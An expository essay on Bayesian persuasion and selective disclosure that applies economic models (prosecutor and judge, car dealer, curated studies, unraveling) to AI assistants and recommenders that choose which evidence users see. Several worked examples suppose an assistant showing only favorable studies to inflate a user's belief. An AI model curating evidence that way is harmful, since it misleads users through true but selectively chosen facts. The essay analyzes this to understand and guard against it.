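# When the receiver does not know how the evidence was selected: Bayesian persuasion and opaque AI curation

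## What Bayesian persuasion assumes the receiver knows

Bayesian persuasion is a model from economics and game theory in which one party, the sender, chooses what information another party, the receiver, will see. The receiver forms a belief from it and then acts, and her action matters to both of them. The sender can influence her only by choosing the information, so he cannot pay her, threaten her or misreport what it shows. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the model its present form and applied it to litigators, lobbyists and salespeople.

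AI systems now do much of this choosing. A recommender picks a handful of items from a very large stock, and a language model answering a question about a medicine picks which facts to include. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, count AI platforms, assistants built on language models and automated warning systems as senders. The standard model assumes that the receiver knows the rule by which the sender turns facts into messages, and that she allows for it. This assumption fits AI systems badly, because people who use a recommender or a chatbot seldom know any such rule. How much that matters depends on what knowing the rule does for a receiver.

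### The prosecutor and the judge

The *state* is the fact the receiver is unsure about, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Her *prior* is the probability she gives the state before any message arrives, and her *posterior* is the probability she gives it afterwards. The *signal structure* is the rule that gives the probability of each message in each state (Kamenica and Gentzkow call this the "signal"). *Commitment* means that the sender fixes the signal structure before he learns the state and cannot depart from it later.

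The receiver gets from prior to posterior by Bayes' rule:

Pr(state | message) = Pr(state) × Pr(message | state) ÷ Pr(message)

Here Pr(message) is the sum, over all possible states, of Pr(state) × Pr(message | state). The prior gives Pr(state), and the signal structure gives Pr(message | state). A receiver who does not know the signal structure therefore lacks the second term.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. Both start with a prior probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a utility of 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one, and 0 otherwise. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses an investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, what to ask the expert witness), and the law requires him to report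 its full outcome.

If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits, since the defendant is more likely innocent than guilty. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. His best investigation gets more convictions than either of these. It has two possible outcomes, g (which points to guilt) and i (which points to innocence). A guilty defendant always produces g, while an innocent one produces g with probability 3/7 and i with probability 4/7.

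Of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty and 700 are innocent. The investigation returns g for all the guilty defendants and 300 of the innocent ones, and i for the other 400. When the judge sees i, she knows the defendant is innocent and acquits. When she sees g, she knows the defendant is one of 600, half of them guilty, so her posterior probability of guilt is exactly 0.5. She is then indifferent between the two verdicts, and by the model's convention an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers, so she convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

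The prosecutor chooses 3/7 because it is the largest share of innocent defendants that can yield g while the judge still convicts after seeing g. If the share were any larger, her posterior after g would fall below 0.5 and she would acquit everybody. The prosecutor would get fewer convictions with a smaller share.

### Where the rule enters

All of this depends on the paper's assumption that "Receiver observes Sender's choice of the signal and a signal realization", which means she sees both the message and the rule that produced it. The judge reaches 0.5 only because she knows that innocent defendants yield g with probability 3/7. Under other rules, g could justify any posterior from 0.3, if innocent defendants always yielded it, to 1, if they never did. A judge who knew only that the prosecutor wants convictions would know which way to correct, but not by how much.

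The prosecutor influences the receiver through the tests he runs, since he must report whatever they show. The same mathematics covers a sender who already holds all the evidence and commits to a rule for disclosing it. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples are a school that adopts a coarse grading policy and an agency that chooses how to score hospitals. This second case is closer to AI curation. The *evidence pool* is all the items the sender could have shown, including those he withholds, and the *selection rule* is the part of the signal structure that determines which items the receiver sees.

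### Three assumptions under one name

Economists tend to call this arrangement "commitment". The term covers at least three assumptions: the sender has bound himself to a rule, the receiver knows the rule, and she uses it to update her beliefs correctly.

Published definitions of commitment mix assumptions about what the receiver knows with assumptions about how the sender behaves. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) define commitment to mean that the sender chooses a signal structure in advance, honestly tells the receiver what it is, and then follows it. Only the second of these conditions concerns what the receiver knows. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, also find "several logically distinct elements" in the assumption, but divide it differently: the sender gathers information in public, discloses all of it, and cannot fabricate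 any. In *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, Zhang and Li (2026) sort the models around Bayesian persuasion by who knows what, and warn that readers easily confuse a rule that the receiver cannot see with a rule that does not fully bind.

Suppose that only commitment fails, so the judge still understands the prosecutor perfectly, but he can say whatever he likes after seeing the evidence. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, gives a simple argument that he then cannot persuade her. If some message made conviction more likely, he would send it in every case, and a message sent in every case carries no information. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, likewise observe that a conviction-seeking prosecutor without commitment power cannot credibly tell the judge anything useful.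 His conviction rate falls from 60% to zero. Nobody has misled the judge, who acquits everyone, as she would have without him. In this sense, commitment helps the sender more than the receiver. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender's gain with commitment is at least as large as in any other communication game between the same two parties.

A sender can also do without commitment and lose nothing. Arieli and Stewart study a sender who runs experiments in private, in a number the receiver does not know, and discloses whichever results he likes. He can still do as well as a fully committed sender, provided that he can always run at least one experiment and that the receiver has some action with which to punish unexpected disclosures. But this result describes an equilibrium, in which the receiver's beliefs about the sender's behavior are correct. She does not see him choose what to disclose,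 yet she knows his strategy and discounts accordingly. Lin and colleagues note the same about cheap talk, the economists' name for costless, non-binding messages, where nobody tells the receiver the rule in advance and it enters through the analysis of equilibrium. Removing commitment from the model thus leaves in place the assumption that the receiver knows the rule, which now comes from the definition of the game's solution instead of the description of the game.

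The receiver may also not know the rule even when the sender commits to one. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the sender follows a fixed rule that the receiver has never seen, so the receiver acts on an estimate drawn from experience. The third assumption, that the receiver updates by Bayes' rule, can fail while the first two hold. In Pan and colleagues' model, the sender announces his signal structure and follows it, but the receiver moves only part of the way from her prior to the posterior that Bayes' rule gives. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that people often underweight the advice of algorithms in this way.

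Critics have focused on the commitment assumption. Little considers it a stretch for most talk between individuals but more plausible when the sender sets up something durable, such as general guidance to a media outlet on how much criticism of the government to allow. A recommender or language model that applies the same code or trained weights to many users looks more like the durable case. If so, commitment may be the easiest of the three assumptions to defend for AI systems, although the operator can always change the code. Zhang and Li also point out that a platform may follow a binding policy in some instances and use its discretion in others, and that the user cannot tell which.

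In the settings where Kamenica and Gentzkow find commitment realistic, the receiver usually learns the rule too. Medical journals require researchers to enter a randomized trial in a public registry before they enrol anyone. Registration commits the researchers to a design and lets readers see it. A ranking algorithm can commit a platform to a selection rule just as firmly without showing users the rule.

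### What knowing the rule secures

A receiver who knows the rule and updates on it correctly has two guarantees. One concerns her beliefs and the other her payoff.

The sender cannot move her beliefs on average. If we weight each posterior by how often it occurs, the posteriors average to the prior, a property called *Bayes plausibility*. The proof takes two lines, with the sums running over all the messages:

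Σ Pr(message) × Pr(guilty | message) = Σ Pr(guilty and message)

Σ Pr(guilty and message) = Pr(guilty)

The first line is the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one message arrives in each case, so the messages divide up all the cases in which the defendant is guilty. The judge holds a posterior of 0 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in 60%, so the average posterior is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Little's intuition is that a receiver who expected the next message to make her more confident, on average, should raise her prior now.

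The first line uses the assumption that the receiver knows the sender's rule. The rule the sender really uses determines how often each message arrives, and the rule the receiver has in mind determines her posteriors. The identity requires the two rules to be the same. If they differ, her average posterior can be far from the prior, and a sender can then shift her beliefs systematically.

Bayes plausibility is also the only restriction that a rational receiver places on the sender. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some signal structure. In the prosecutor's case, every conviction needs a posterior of at least 0.5, and the posteriors must average 0.3. The share of convictions times 0.5 therefore cannot exceed 0.3, so the prosecutor can win convictions in at most 60% of cases.

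The guarantee covers beliefs, not actions. The judge's average belief stays at 0.3 while her conviction rate goes from zero to 60%, because she convicts once her belief reaches 0.5 and the prosecutor exploits this threshold by bringing her to exactly that belief in as many cases as possible. Little works through a case without a threshold, in which the receiver's action rises smoothly with her belief and the sender's payoff rises in proportion to the action. The gains from good news and the losses from bad news then cancel, so the sender is indifferent among all signal structures.

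The receiver's average payoff cannot be lower than it would be with no information because, as Lin and colleagues point out, she can always ignore the sender and act on her prior. After each message, she picks the best action given her posterior. The action she would have taken without a message is still available, so her choice is at least as good after every message, and therefore on average. This argument again requires her posteriors to be correct, since the best action given a mistaken posterior may be worse than the one she would have taken with no information. The guarantee also applies only to averages, so in a particular case a message can lead her to convict an innocent person whom she would otherwise have acquitted.

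Kamenica and Gentzkow close by inferring from this floor that if real-world persuasion systematically harms receivers, limited rationality may be at play. This leaves out receivers who reason correctly from a mistaken idea of the rule, who are not protected by the floor either.

### What it leaves to the sender

The judge in the example ends up exactly on the floor. Out of every 100 defendants:

| Investigation | Convictions | Guilty acquitted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts |
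|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The judge knows the rule that produces the prosecutor's evidence and applies Bayes' rule perfectly, yet she is right 70% of the time with or without that evidence. The investigation replaces her wrongful acquittals with an equal number of wrongful convictions, while the prosecutor's conviction rate rises from zero to 60%. Lauwers and Van Cayseele add in *Who is afraid of Bayesian persuasion?* that the scheme harms the innocent people she convicts, who do not appear in the model. Whether influence on these terms can be legitimate is a separate, moral question.

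The judge gains nothing because she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting after g, and she acquits after i. Her payoff therefore equals that of a judge who acquits everyone without reading the file. The same thing happens in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a firm that decides how much a customer may learn from trying its product. The firm's best trial sorts customers into those who are sure the product is not for them and those who are just barely willing to buy, and the firm extracts all the consumer surplus.

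This does not always happen, because how the gain is split depends on the two parties' preferences. In another example from the same paper, a lobbyist commissions a study for a politician who wants to match her policy to the facts. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average of the right policy and a fixed extreme one. If the right policy has more than half the weight, his best choice is to reveal everything, and the politician gets the full benefit. If it has less than half, he commissions nothing. The receiver's knowledge of the rule is the same in all these examples, but her share of the gain ranges from none to all of it.

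Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that because g leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, even a little further information of her own after g would increase her payoff. She would also benefit from being hard to convince, provided that the prosecutor knows it. Suppose she moves only halfway from her prior to the correct posterior, as in Pan and colleagues' model. The old message g would bring her to 0.4, and she would acquit. To get a conviction, the prosecutor now needs evidence that would justify a posterior of 0.7, so only about 18% of innocent defendants can yield g. Convictions drop to 43%, and she is right 87% of the time. She does better here than a judge who updates perfectly, because the prosecutor has to bring stronger evidence. A judge who updates perfectly could get a similar effect if she could bind herself in advance to acquit unless the evidence was conclusive,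 since full disclosure would then be an equilibrium.

Competition between senders can help the receiver even more. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) studies several senders who commit to signal structures, which the receiver inspects before choosing one sender to hear from. In the paper's example, a policy is as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and each expert wants it adopted regardless, except for a small chance that he shares the policymaker's aims. If that chance is one in ten, a policymaker with a single expert decides correctly 55% of the time. With two experts to choose between, he decides correctly every time, because an expert whose rule reveals less than everything loses him to a rival whose rule reveals slightly more. Hearing both experts can be worse, since in one equilibrium he then decides correctly only about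 60% of the time. The benefit of choosing between experts depends on the policymaker being able to compare their rules before he picks one.

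## What goes wrong in the update when the selection rule is hidden

A receiver can have a correct prior, read each message accurately and apply Bayes' rule correctly, yet still reach the wrong belief because she assumes a different signal structure from the one the sender uses. Economists say that she has a *misspecified model*, meaning a mistaken account of how her messages come about.

### The wrong rule in Bayes' formula

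Let T(m | state) be the probability of message m under the sender's true rule, and A(m | state) its probability under the rule the receiver assumes. T(m) and A(m) are the overall frequencies of m under the two rules, again summed over the states. After message m, the receiver's posterior for guilt is

Posterior(m) = Pr(guilty) × A(m | guilty) ÷ A(m)

The true rule does not enter this formula. It determines only how often she receives each message, so her average posterior is

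Σ T(m) × Posterior(m) = Σ T(m) × Pr(guilty) × A(m | guilty) ÷ A(m)

If she had the rule right, T(m) and A(m) would cancel and the sum would equal the prior. Otherwise it can differ from the prior, and the difference is

Σ [T(m) − A(m)] × Posterior(m)

The receiver's posteriors average to her prior when messages arrive as often as she expects. If incriminating messages arrive more often than she expects, and exonerating ones less often, her average belief in guilt rises above the prior.

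Suppose the judge assumes that the prosecutor runs his optimal investigation, but he has chosen a test that returns g for everybody. He can mislead her while reporting every result truthfully, because she is wrong about which test he ran. She expects g in 60% of cases and gets it in all of them. Each time, her posterior rises to 0.5 and she convicts. Her average posterior is therefore 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the formula gives the same gap: (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 + (0 − 0.4) × 0 = 0.2. She is right 30% of the time. With no information, she would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time, so both guarantees have failed.

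*Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) shows that when there are finitely many states and the receiver rules none of them out, Bayesian updating on a wrong model puts essentially no restriction on her posteriors. *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2024) finds one restriction under a stricter assumption. If the receiver considers possible exactly those messages that can occur, her belief cannot move in the same direction after every message. The assumption fails for the deceived judge, who expects the message i 40% of the time although it never arrives. That message would have lowered her belief, and every message she does receive raises it.

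She could not have found the mistake by examining her expectations, because before the trial she expected her posteriors to average 0.3, which was her prior. Bohren and Hauser show that anyone who updates by Bayes' rule on a wrong model always expects their future beliefs to average to their prior. The mistake appears only when someone compares that forecast with what happens.

### When the average stays at the prior

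Even that comparison can miss the fault, because the frequencies can match while the messages go to different cases from those the receiver assumes. If T(m) equals A(m) for every message, the two cancel in the formula and her average posterior equals the prior, whether or not she has the rule right.

*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) gives an example with the same numbers as the judge's, but with a car buyer in place of the judge and good cars in place of guilty defendants. The dealer promises to pass all the good cars and 3/7 of the bad ones. The buyer cannot see how he rates each car, but she can see that 60% of them pass. He then fails all the good cars and passes an equal number of extra bad ones, so the pass rate stays at 60%. After a pass, she believes the car is good with probability 0.5, but the true probability is 0. After a fail, she believes it is certainly bad, but three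 in four of the failed cars are good. Her posteriors still average to the prior of 0.3.

A judge would fare terribly under the same switch. Here are her results, out of 100 defendants, when she assumes the optimal rule throughout:

| What the prosecutor really does | Convictions | Average posterior | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule she assumes | 60 | 0.3 | 70 |
| Reports g for everyone | 100 | 0.5 | 30 |
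| Reports g for 60 innocent defendants, i for the rest | 60 | 0.3 | 10 |

Comparing a receiver's average posterior with her prior is therefore an incomplete test for deception. If her prior is right and she updates correctly, a gap between the two shows that she is wrong about the selection rule. The absence of a gap is little evidence that she is right about it, and the judge in this table does worst in a case with no gap.

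Whether a sender gains from such a switch depends on his preferences. The dealer gains because an unsold good car is worth something to him and an unsold bad one is worth nothing. With Lin and Liu's payoffs, his payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.5 per car. The prosecutor gains nothing, since he cares only about the number of convictions. A school that wants all its graduates hired, but the able ones most of all, would lose. Lin and Liu prove that a sender whose payoff does not depend on the state never gains from a switch that leaves the message frequencies unchanged. A receiver who can observe those frequencies therefore has some protection against a prosecutor, or against a platform that earns the same from every sale. Observing them does not protect her against the dealer, and a buyer who understood his incentives would refuse every car.

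A receiver who underreacts can also hold beliefs that average to the prior. If the prosecutor uses the original rule, the judge who moves only halfway to the correct posterior, as in Pan and colleagues' model, ends at 0.4 after g and 0.15 after i. Both beliefs are wrong, but they still average to the prior, since 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.3. A judge who applied Bayes' rule in full but thought that 80% of guilty defendants and 51% of innocent ones yield g would hold the same beliefs. Bohren and Hauser show that many familiar biases are equivalent to a mistaken model of this kind. Someone who sees only the judge's beliefs therefore cannot tell whether she distrusts the evidence or is wrong about how it was produced.

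### Three favorable studies

The dealer misleads by breaking a promise, but a sender can also mislead a receiver who does not know how he selected the evidence, even if all of it is sound.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a product works and starts with a prior of 0.5 that it does. Each study is independent of the others and is favorable with probability 0.8 if the product works and 0.4 if it does not. An assistant shows her three genuine studies, all favorable.

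If the three are a random sample, the probability of this message is 0.8³ = 0.512 if the product works and 0.4³ = 0.064 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.512 ÷ 0.064 = 8. Since the prior odds are even, the posterior probability that the product works is 8 ÷ (8 + 1), or 89%.

Now suppose the evidence pool contains ten studies, and the selection rule is to show three favorable ones whenever the pool has them. The probability of the message is then the probability that at least three of the ten are favorable. If q is the chance that a single study is favorable, the probability of exactly k favorable studies in ten is

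C(10, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k studies out of ten. If the product does not work, q is 0.4, and the pools with too few favorable studies have these probabilities:

- None favorable: 0.6¹⁰ = 0.006
- One favorable: 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ = 0.040
- Two favorable: 45 × 0.4² × 0.6⁸ = 0.121

If the product is useless, the probabilities of zero, one and two favorable studies add up to 0.167, so the assistant can find three favorable studies 83.3% of the time. If the product works, the same probabilities, calculated with 0.8 in place of 0.4, add up to less than 0.0001, so the assistant can almost always find three. The likelihood ratio is 0.9999 ÷ 0.833, or about 1.2. With a 50% prior, the posterior is 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or 55%, so the three studies barely change the probability that the product works.

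The size of the pool matters as much as the rule:

| How the three favorable studies reached the user | Probability if it works | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of three | 0.512 | 0.064 | 8 | 89% |
| Three favorable ones from a pool of 5 | 0.942 | 0.317 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Three favorable ones from a pool of 10 | 0.9999 | 0.833 | 1.2 | 55% |
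| Three favorable ones from a pool of 20 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.004 | 50% |
| Every favorable study in a pool of 10 | 0.0008 | 0.215 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

A sender with twenty studies to choose from can nearly always find three that favor the product, so finding them is almost no evidence that it works. A user who knew the selection rule exactly, but not how many studies the sender had, could still put the probability that the product works anywhere between 50% and 89%.

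In the last row, the assistant follows a different rule and shows every favorable study he has. If he shows three, the other seven must be unfavorable, and the user should be almost certain that the product does not work. This rule sounds at least as innocent as the others, and the user would see the same screen.

The error also accumulates over many products. Suppose half of all products work, and the assistant always shows the three most favorable studies from a pool of ten. A user who thinks they are a random sample expects to see three favorable studies for 29% of products, but sees them for 92%. On average, she believes a product has about an 85% chance of working.

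### Why true statements mislead

The user went wrong even though everything she believed about the three studies was true. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2003) analyzes this kind of error using well-known puzzles. In one of them, two of three prisoners, a, b and c, are to die. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully says "b". Either a or c must then be the one spared, so a reasons that his chance of execution has fallen from 2/3 to 1/2. But he would have reasoned the same way if the jailer had said "c", so either answer would have made him more hopeful.

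The right conclusion for a depends on the jailer's rule. If the jailer picks at random whenever he has a choice, a's chance of execution is still 2/3. If the jailer avoids saying "c" whenever he can, hearing "b" lowers that chance to 1/2, but hearing "c" would have meant that a was certain to be executed. His figure of 1/2 would also be correct, after either name, if the jailer had drawn a name at random from the two condemned men, with a included in the draw. He has treated a selected fact as a random one, as the user did with the studies.

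Grünwald and Halpern take from statistics the exact condition, called *coarsening at random*, under which a receiver may ignore the selection rule and just rule out whatever the message excludes. The message must be equally probable in every situation in which it is true. Suppose the user learns that studies 2, 5 and 7 are favorable. If the assistant chose those numbers before seeing any results, he would have reported on the same three studies however the other seven came out, so the condition holds and 89% is right. If he looked first and picked three favorable studies at random, the condition fails. He would always send this message if only 2, 5 and 7 were favorable, but only once in 120 times if all ten were. Because the message is least likely to come from the most favorable pools, it is weaker evidence for the product than it looks.

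Grünwald and Halpern find that the condition holds rather rarely, and in some settings no rule can satisfy it. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example with a die. The sender sees the roll and reports either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6", whichever is true. After a 1 he has to report "1 to 4", and after a 5 he has to report "3 to 6". For the condition to hold for both reports, he would always have to make both after a 3, which is impossible. A receiver who gives each of the four numbers in a report a probability of 1/4 is therefore wrong after at least one of the two reports, whatever the rule. If the sender tosses a coin when both reports are true, the probability of a 3 after "1 to 4" is 1/6.

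### False accounts of true data

In these examples the receiver came up with the wrong rule herself, but the sender can also supply it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, call this *model persuasion*. The sender, who cannot change or hide the data, proposes a "model", meaning an account of how probable the data would be in each state. This model takes the place of A in the mismatch formula.

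In their main example, an investor considers an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, she thought every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. If a single rate governs all five startups, as is true in the example, her estimate for the sixth is (3 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or 57%. The persuader tells her that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three count. This raises her estimate to (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 80%.

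Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that she adopts whichever account makes the record more probable. This exact sequence has a probability of 1.7% under the true account and 8.3% under the false one, which attributes the failures to a low success rate and the successes to a high one. She therefore adopts the false account even though she has heard the true one. A longer record may not protect her, since it gives the persuader more points at which to claim the rate changed.

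An account that fits the data well can change her mind only so much, because it makes the data unsurprising, and unsurprising data should not move her far. In another of their examples, an investor thinks 20% of funds are good and will invest in a fund if she is at least 50% sure it is good. She believes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns in a given year. Under this account, a fund with high returns has a 43% chance of being good, so she declines. A broker who claims that only good funds have high returns will fail, because high returns would then occur at most 20% of the time, compared with 35% under her own account. But he can claim that all good funds and about 19% of bad ones have high returns. This fits the data as well as her account does and raises her estimate to 57%, so she invests.

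A receiver who does not know the sender's rule can lose on average, unlike one who does. Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the effect on her into the gain from replacing her own account of the evidence with the true one and the loss from replacing the true account with the persuader's. A patient who cannot read a test result may be better off even if her doctor slants the explanation. If her own account was already correct, the first part is zero, so she can only lose.

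Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver naively ignores the fact that the persuader picked his story after seeing the data. She too overlooks a selection rule, one that selects among interpretations instead of studies. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider receivers who demand a better fit from persuaders with an obvious interest, and find that their results hold qualitatively. Such skepticism can backfire because it makes the receiver less responsive to all data. The assumption about fit has some experimental support. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) cites work by Aina and Schneider in which many subjects relied only on the best-fitting account.

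Competition between senders helps the receiver less here than when they commit to rules she can inspect. Schwartzstein and Sunderam return to the courtroom example, with a prosecutor and a defense attorney offering rival readings of the same evidence. A juror who is open to any reading reaches the verdict she would have given on her prior alone, because the attorney her prior favors can offer a reading that confirms it. When the attorneys instead compete by choosing what evidence to gather, under rules the juror knows, all the evidence comes out.

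A persuader who offers several accounts in advance can do even more. In Aina's *Tailored Stories* (2024), a politician tells voters before an election both that the count is fair and that it may be rigged. Suppose a voter is 60% confident that he will be the rightful winner. In the fair account, the reported result is right 95% of the time. In the rigged account, officials report a loss whenever he has won, and half the time when he has not. If they report a win, the fair account fits better, and her confidence rises to 97%. If they report a loss, the rigged account fits better, and her confidence rises to 75%. A receiver with a single account, who expects only messages that can occur, could never become more confident after both results. Aina shows that with two states and two messages, the persuader can produce the widest range of beliefs when the prior is near 50%, and any beliefs he likes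 when it is exactly 50%.

More careful reasoning does not always help. Burkovskaya and Starkov study a receiver who accepts a causal claim only if the data she has seen rule out every rival. In their example, people with MBA degrees earn more, but only because ability and social skills lead both to the degree and to higher pay. A business school draws an employee's attention to job experience, which also raises pay. In the true data, experience and education are unrelated overall but correlated among people with the same pay. Only one causal diagram of these three variables alone fits this pattern, and in it the degree raises pay, so the employee concludes that it does. Her conclusion would be sound if the school had left out nothing that affects both education and pay. To correct it, her employer has to tell her about both ability and social skills, since telling her about only one leaves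 a correlation unexplained.

### Uncertain receivers and mistaken ones

The user with the three studies went wrong because she was sure that they were a random sample. Suppose instead that she gives even odds to two rules: a random sample of three, and three favorable studies from a pool of ten whenever it has them. The probability of seeing three favorable studies is then an average over the rules:

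- If the product works: 0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.9999 = 0.756
- If it does not: 0.5 × 0.064 + 0.5 × 0.833 = 0.448

The three favorable studies raise her belief that the product works to 0.756 ÷ (0.756 + 0.448), or 63%. They also make her more suspicious of the sender. Averaged over working and useless products, a random sample gives three favorable studies 28.8% of the time, and the selective rule gives them 91.6% of the time. Her trust that the sample was random therefore falls from 50% to 0.288 ÷ (0.288 + 0.916), or 24%. Her 63% is the average of 89% (if the sample was random) and 55% (if it was selected), weighted by these revised probabilities. Even weights would have given 72%.

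A user's doubt about the selection rule protects her from the worst losses. Suppose she gains 1 from buying a working product and loses 4 from buying a useless one, so she should buy only if she is at least 80% sure that the product works. Under the selective rule, a user who is certain that the sample is random buys whenever she sees three favorable studies, and loses about 1.17 per product on average. The uncertain user becomes only 63% sure, so she buys nothing, as she would have with no information. But she also buys nothing when the sample really is random, and so gives up a gain of about 0.13 per product.

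In general, a receiver who is uncertain about the rule, but assigns the right probabilities to the possible rules, keeps both guarantees, because a mixture of rules is itself a rule and she knows the mixture. However, the guarantees now hold only on average across senders, not for each one. If both kinds of sender show three studies every time, and the selective one shows his best three, the uncertain user's average belief is about 61% with the selective sender and 39% with the honest one, which average to her prior of 50%. The selective sender still gains from her ignorance, and the honest one loses because she discounts his evidence too.

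Secrecy does not benefit senders as a group if receivers correctly anticipate what they do. *On the Price of Transparency* (Li and Zhu, 2023) compares a sender who announces his rule with one who keeps it private and leaves the receiver to guess it. In equilibrium, the receiver guesses correctly, and the secretive sender never does better than the open one and in some games does far worse. By this result, a sender who profits from hiding his rule does so because receivers guess it wrong.

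The uncertain user's protection depends on her having the right odds, and a newcomer to a recommender or chatbot has little to base them on. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* (2003) uses the Monty Hall puzzle to examine the case in which the receiver knows nothing about how the sender chooses among true messages. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host opens another door that he knows has no car behind it. The probability that her own door hides the car is anywhere from 0 to 1/2, depending on how the host chooses when neither of the other doors hides it. She can still decide, because switching is at least as good as staying at every probability in that range. The range is less helpful to the user with the three studies, whose probability could be anywhere from 0.4% to 89% under the rules in the table.

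A user who doesn't know how an assistant selects its evidence could pick some convenient odds and update on those. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) finds that agents who do this when unsure of the relevant probabilities can do worse, with little data, than if they had ignored the new information. With more data, updating does almost as well as ignoring the information in the worst case, and much better in most others. If the same holds for selection rules, the user has good reason to set aside three studies from an unfamiliar assistant, and less reason once she has checked many of its earlier selections against the facts.

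## How a receiver could work out a rule she has not been shown

The user with the three favorable studies may also know what the assistant wants her to believe, remember how his earlier selections turned out, or simply decide to be careful. Economists have modeled each of these as a substitute for seeing the selection rule, but each works only if she knows something else, such as how much evidence he has.

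### Reading silence as bad news

If buyers know that a seller has checkable evidence and wants to look good, he ends up disclosing all of it. Economists call this *unraveling*. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, traces this classic argument to 1981 work by Grossman and Milgrom.

Suppose the user knows that the assistant holds ten studies, may show as many as he likes, and wants her to think the product works. She can check that a study is genuine, but not that he has shown her everything. If all ten are favorable, he shows all ten, since nothing would look better. If he shows nine, she knows that the tenth is unfavorable. A sender with nine favorable studies does best to show all nine, so one who shows eight must have exactly eight. The same reasoning applies all the way down to zero, so she counts every study he leaves out as unfavorable. She has worked out his rule,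 "show every favorable study", from his interests alone. Under that rule, three favorable studies gave a posterior of 0.4%.

The argument works only if all of its premises hold. If the screen has room for only three studies, senders with three, five or ten favorable ones all show three, and the receiver's posterior is 55%. A cost of disclosure can also give a sender an innocent reason to stay silent, though Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, find that costs do not always prevent unraveling, especially when extreme outcomes are fairly common. They also find that when costs are low or the facts very uncertain, greater uncertainty about the costs makes disclosure less likely. The receiver must also draw the inference. In a laboratory experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes expected receivers to grow more suspicious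 of whichever one they left out, but receivers did not grow more suspicious.

Even complete unraveling reveals only what the sender knows. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender who privately chooses what to learn. If he can prove news good enough to improve on what the receiver would do with no information, she learns everything he has discovered, but he still influences her by choosing what not to learn. The prosecutor, for example, would run the test that brings the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 0.5 and investigate no further.

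Escudé also finds that the receiver does best under rules of evidence that let her verify only conclusive good news. The prosecutor could then win a conviction only by proving guilt, so he would find out the truth about every defendant and report it.

### When the receiver does not know how much he holds

Unraveling depends heavily on the receiver knowing that the sender has evidence. In a model that Dye published in 1985, he has a single piece of evidence with some probability p, and otherwise has nothing to show. Suppose the evidence is a test score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and the seller wants the buyer's estimate of the score to be as high as possible. Let t be her estimate when he is silent. He then discloses any score above t and hides any score below it. Sellers without a score have an average quality of ½, and those hiding one have an average of t/2, so

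t = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

The solution is t = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)). If the seller has a score half the time (p = 0.5), he hides any score below 0.41. If he has one 99% of the time (p = 0.99), he still hides any score below 0.09. He discloses every score only when p is exactly 1.

Gao extends this to large datasets, where the receiver does not know how many observations the sender started with. A sender with bad data can then drop observations until the rest look like a complete dataset from a better state. In the product example, studies are favorable 80% of the time if the product works and 40% if it does not. With 1,000 studies of a useless product, the assistant has about 400 favorable and 600 unfavorable ones. If he drops 500 of the unfavorable ones, the remaining 400 favorable and 100 unfavorable studies look just like 500 studies of a working product.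 He keeps some unfavorable studies because a record without any would look suspicious.

If the user knows that there were 1,000 studies, she knows that 500 are missing and is not misled. Suppose instead that she thinks 500 and 1,000 equally likely, whether or not the product works. The record of 400 and 100 could then come from a working product with 500 studies or a useless one with 1,000, so her posterior stays at 50%. The honest sender with 500 studies has disclosed everything and still cannot convince her. Gao finds more generally that uncertainty about the amount of data benefits senders with a bad case and a lot of data, at the expense of those with a good case and little data. As the uncertainty vanishes, the outcome approaches full information.

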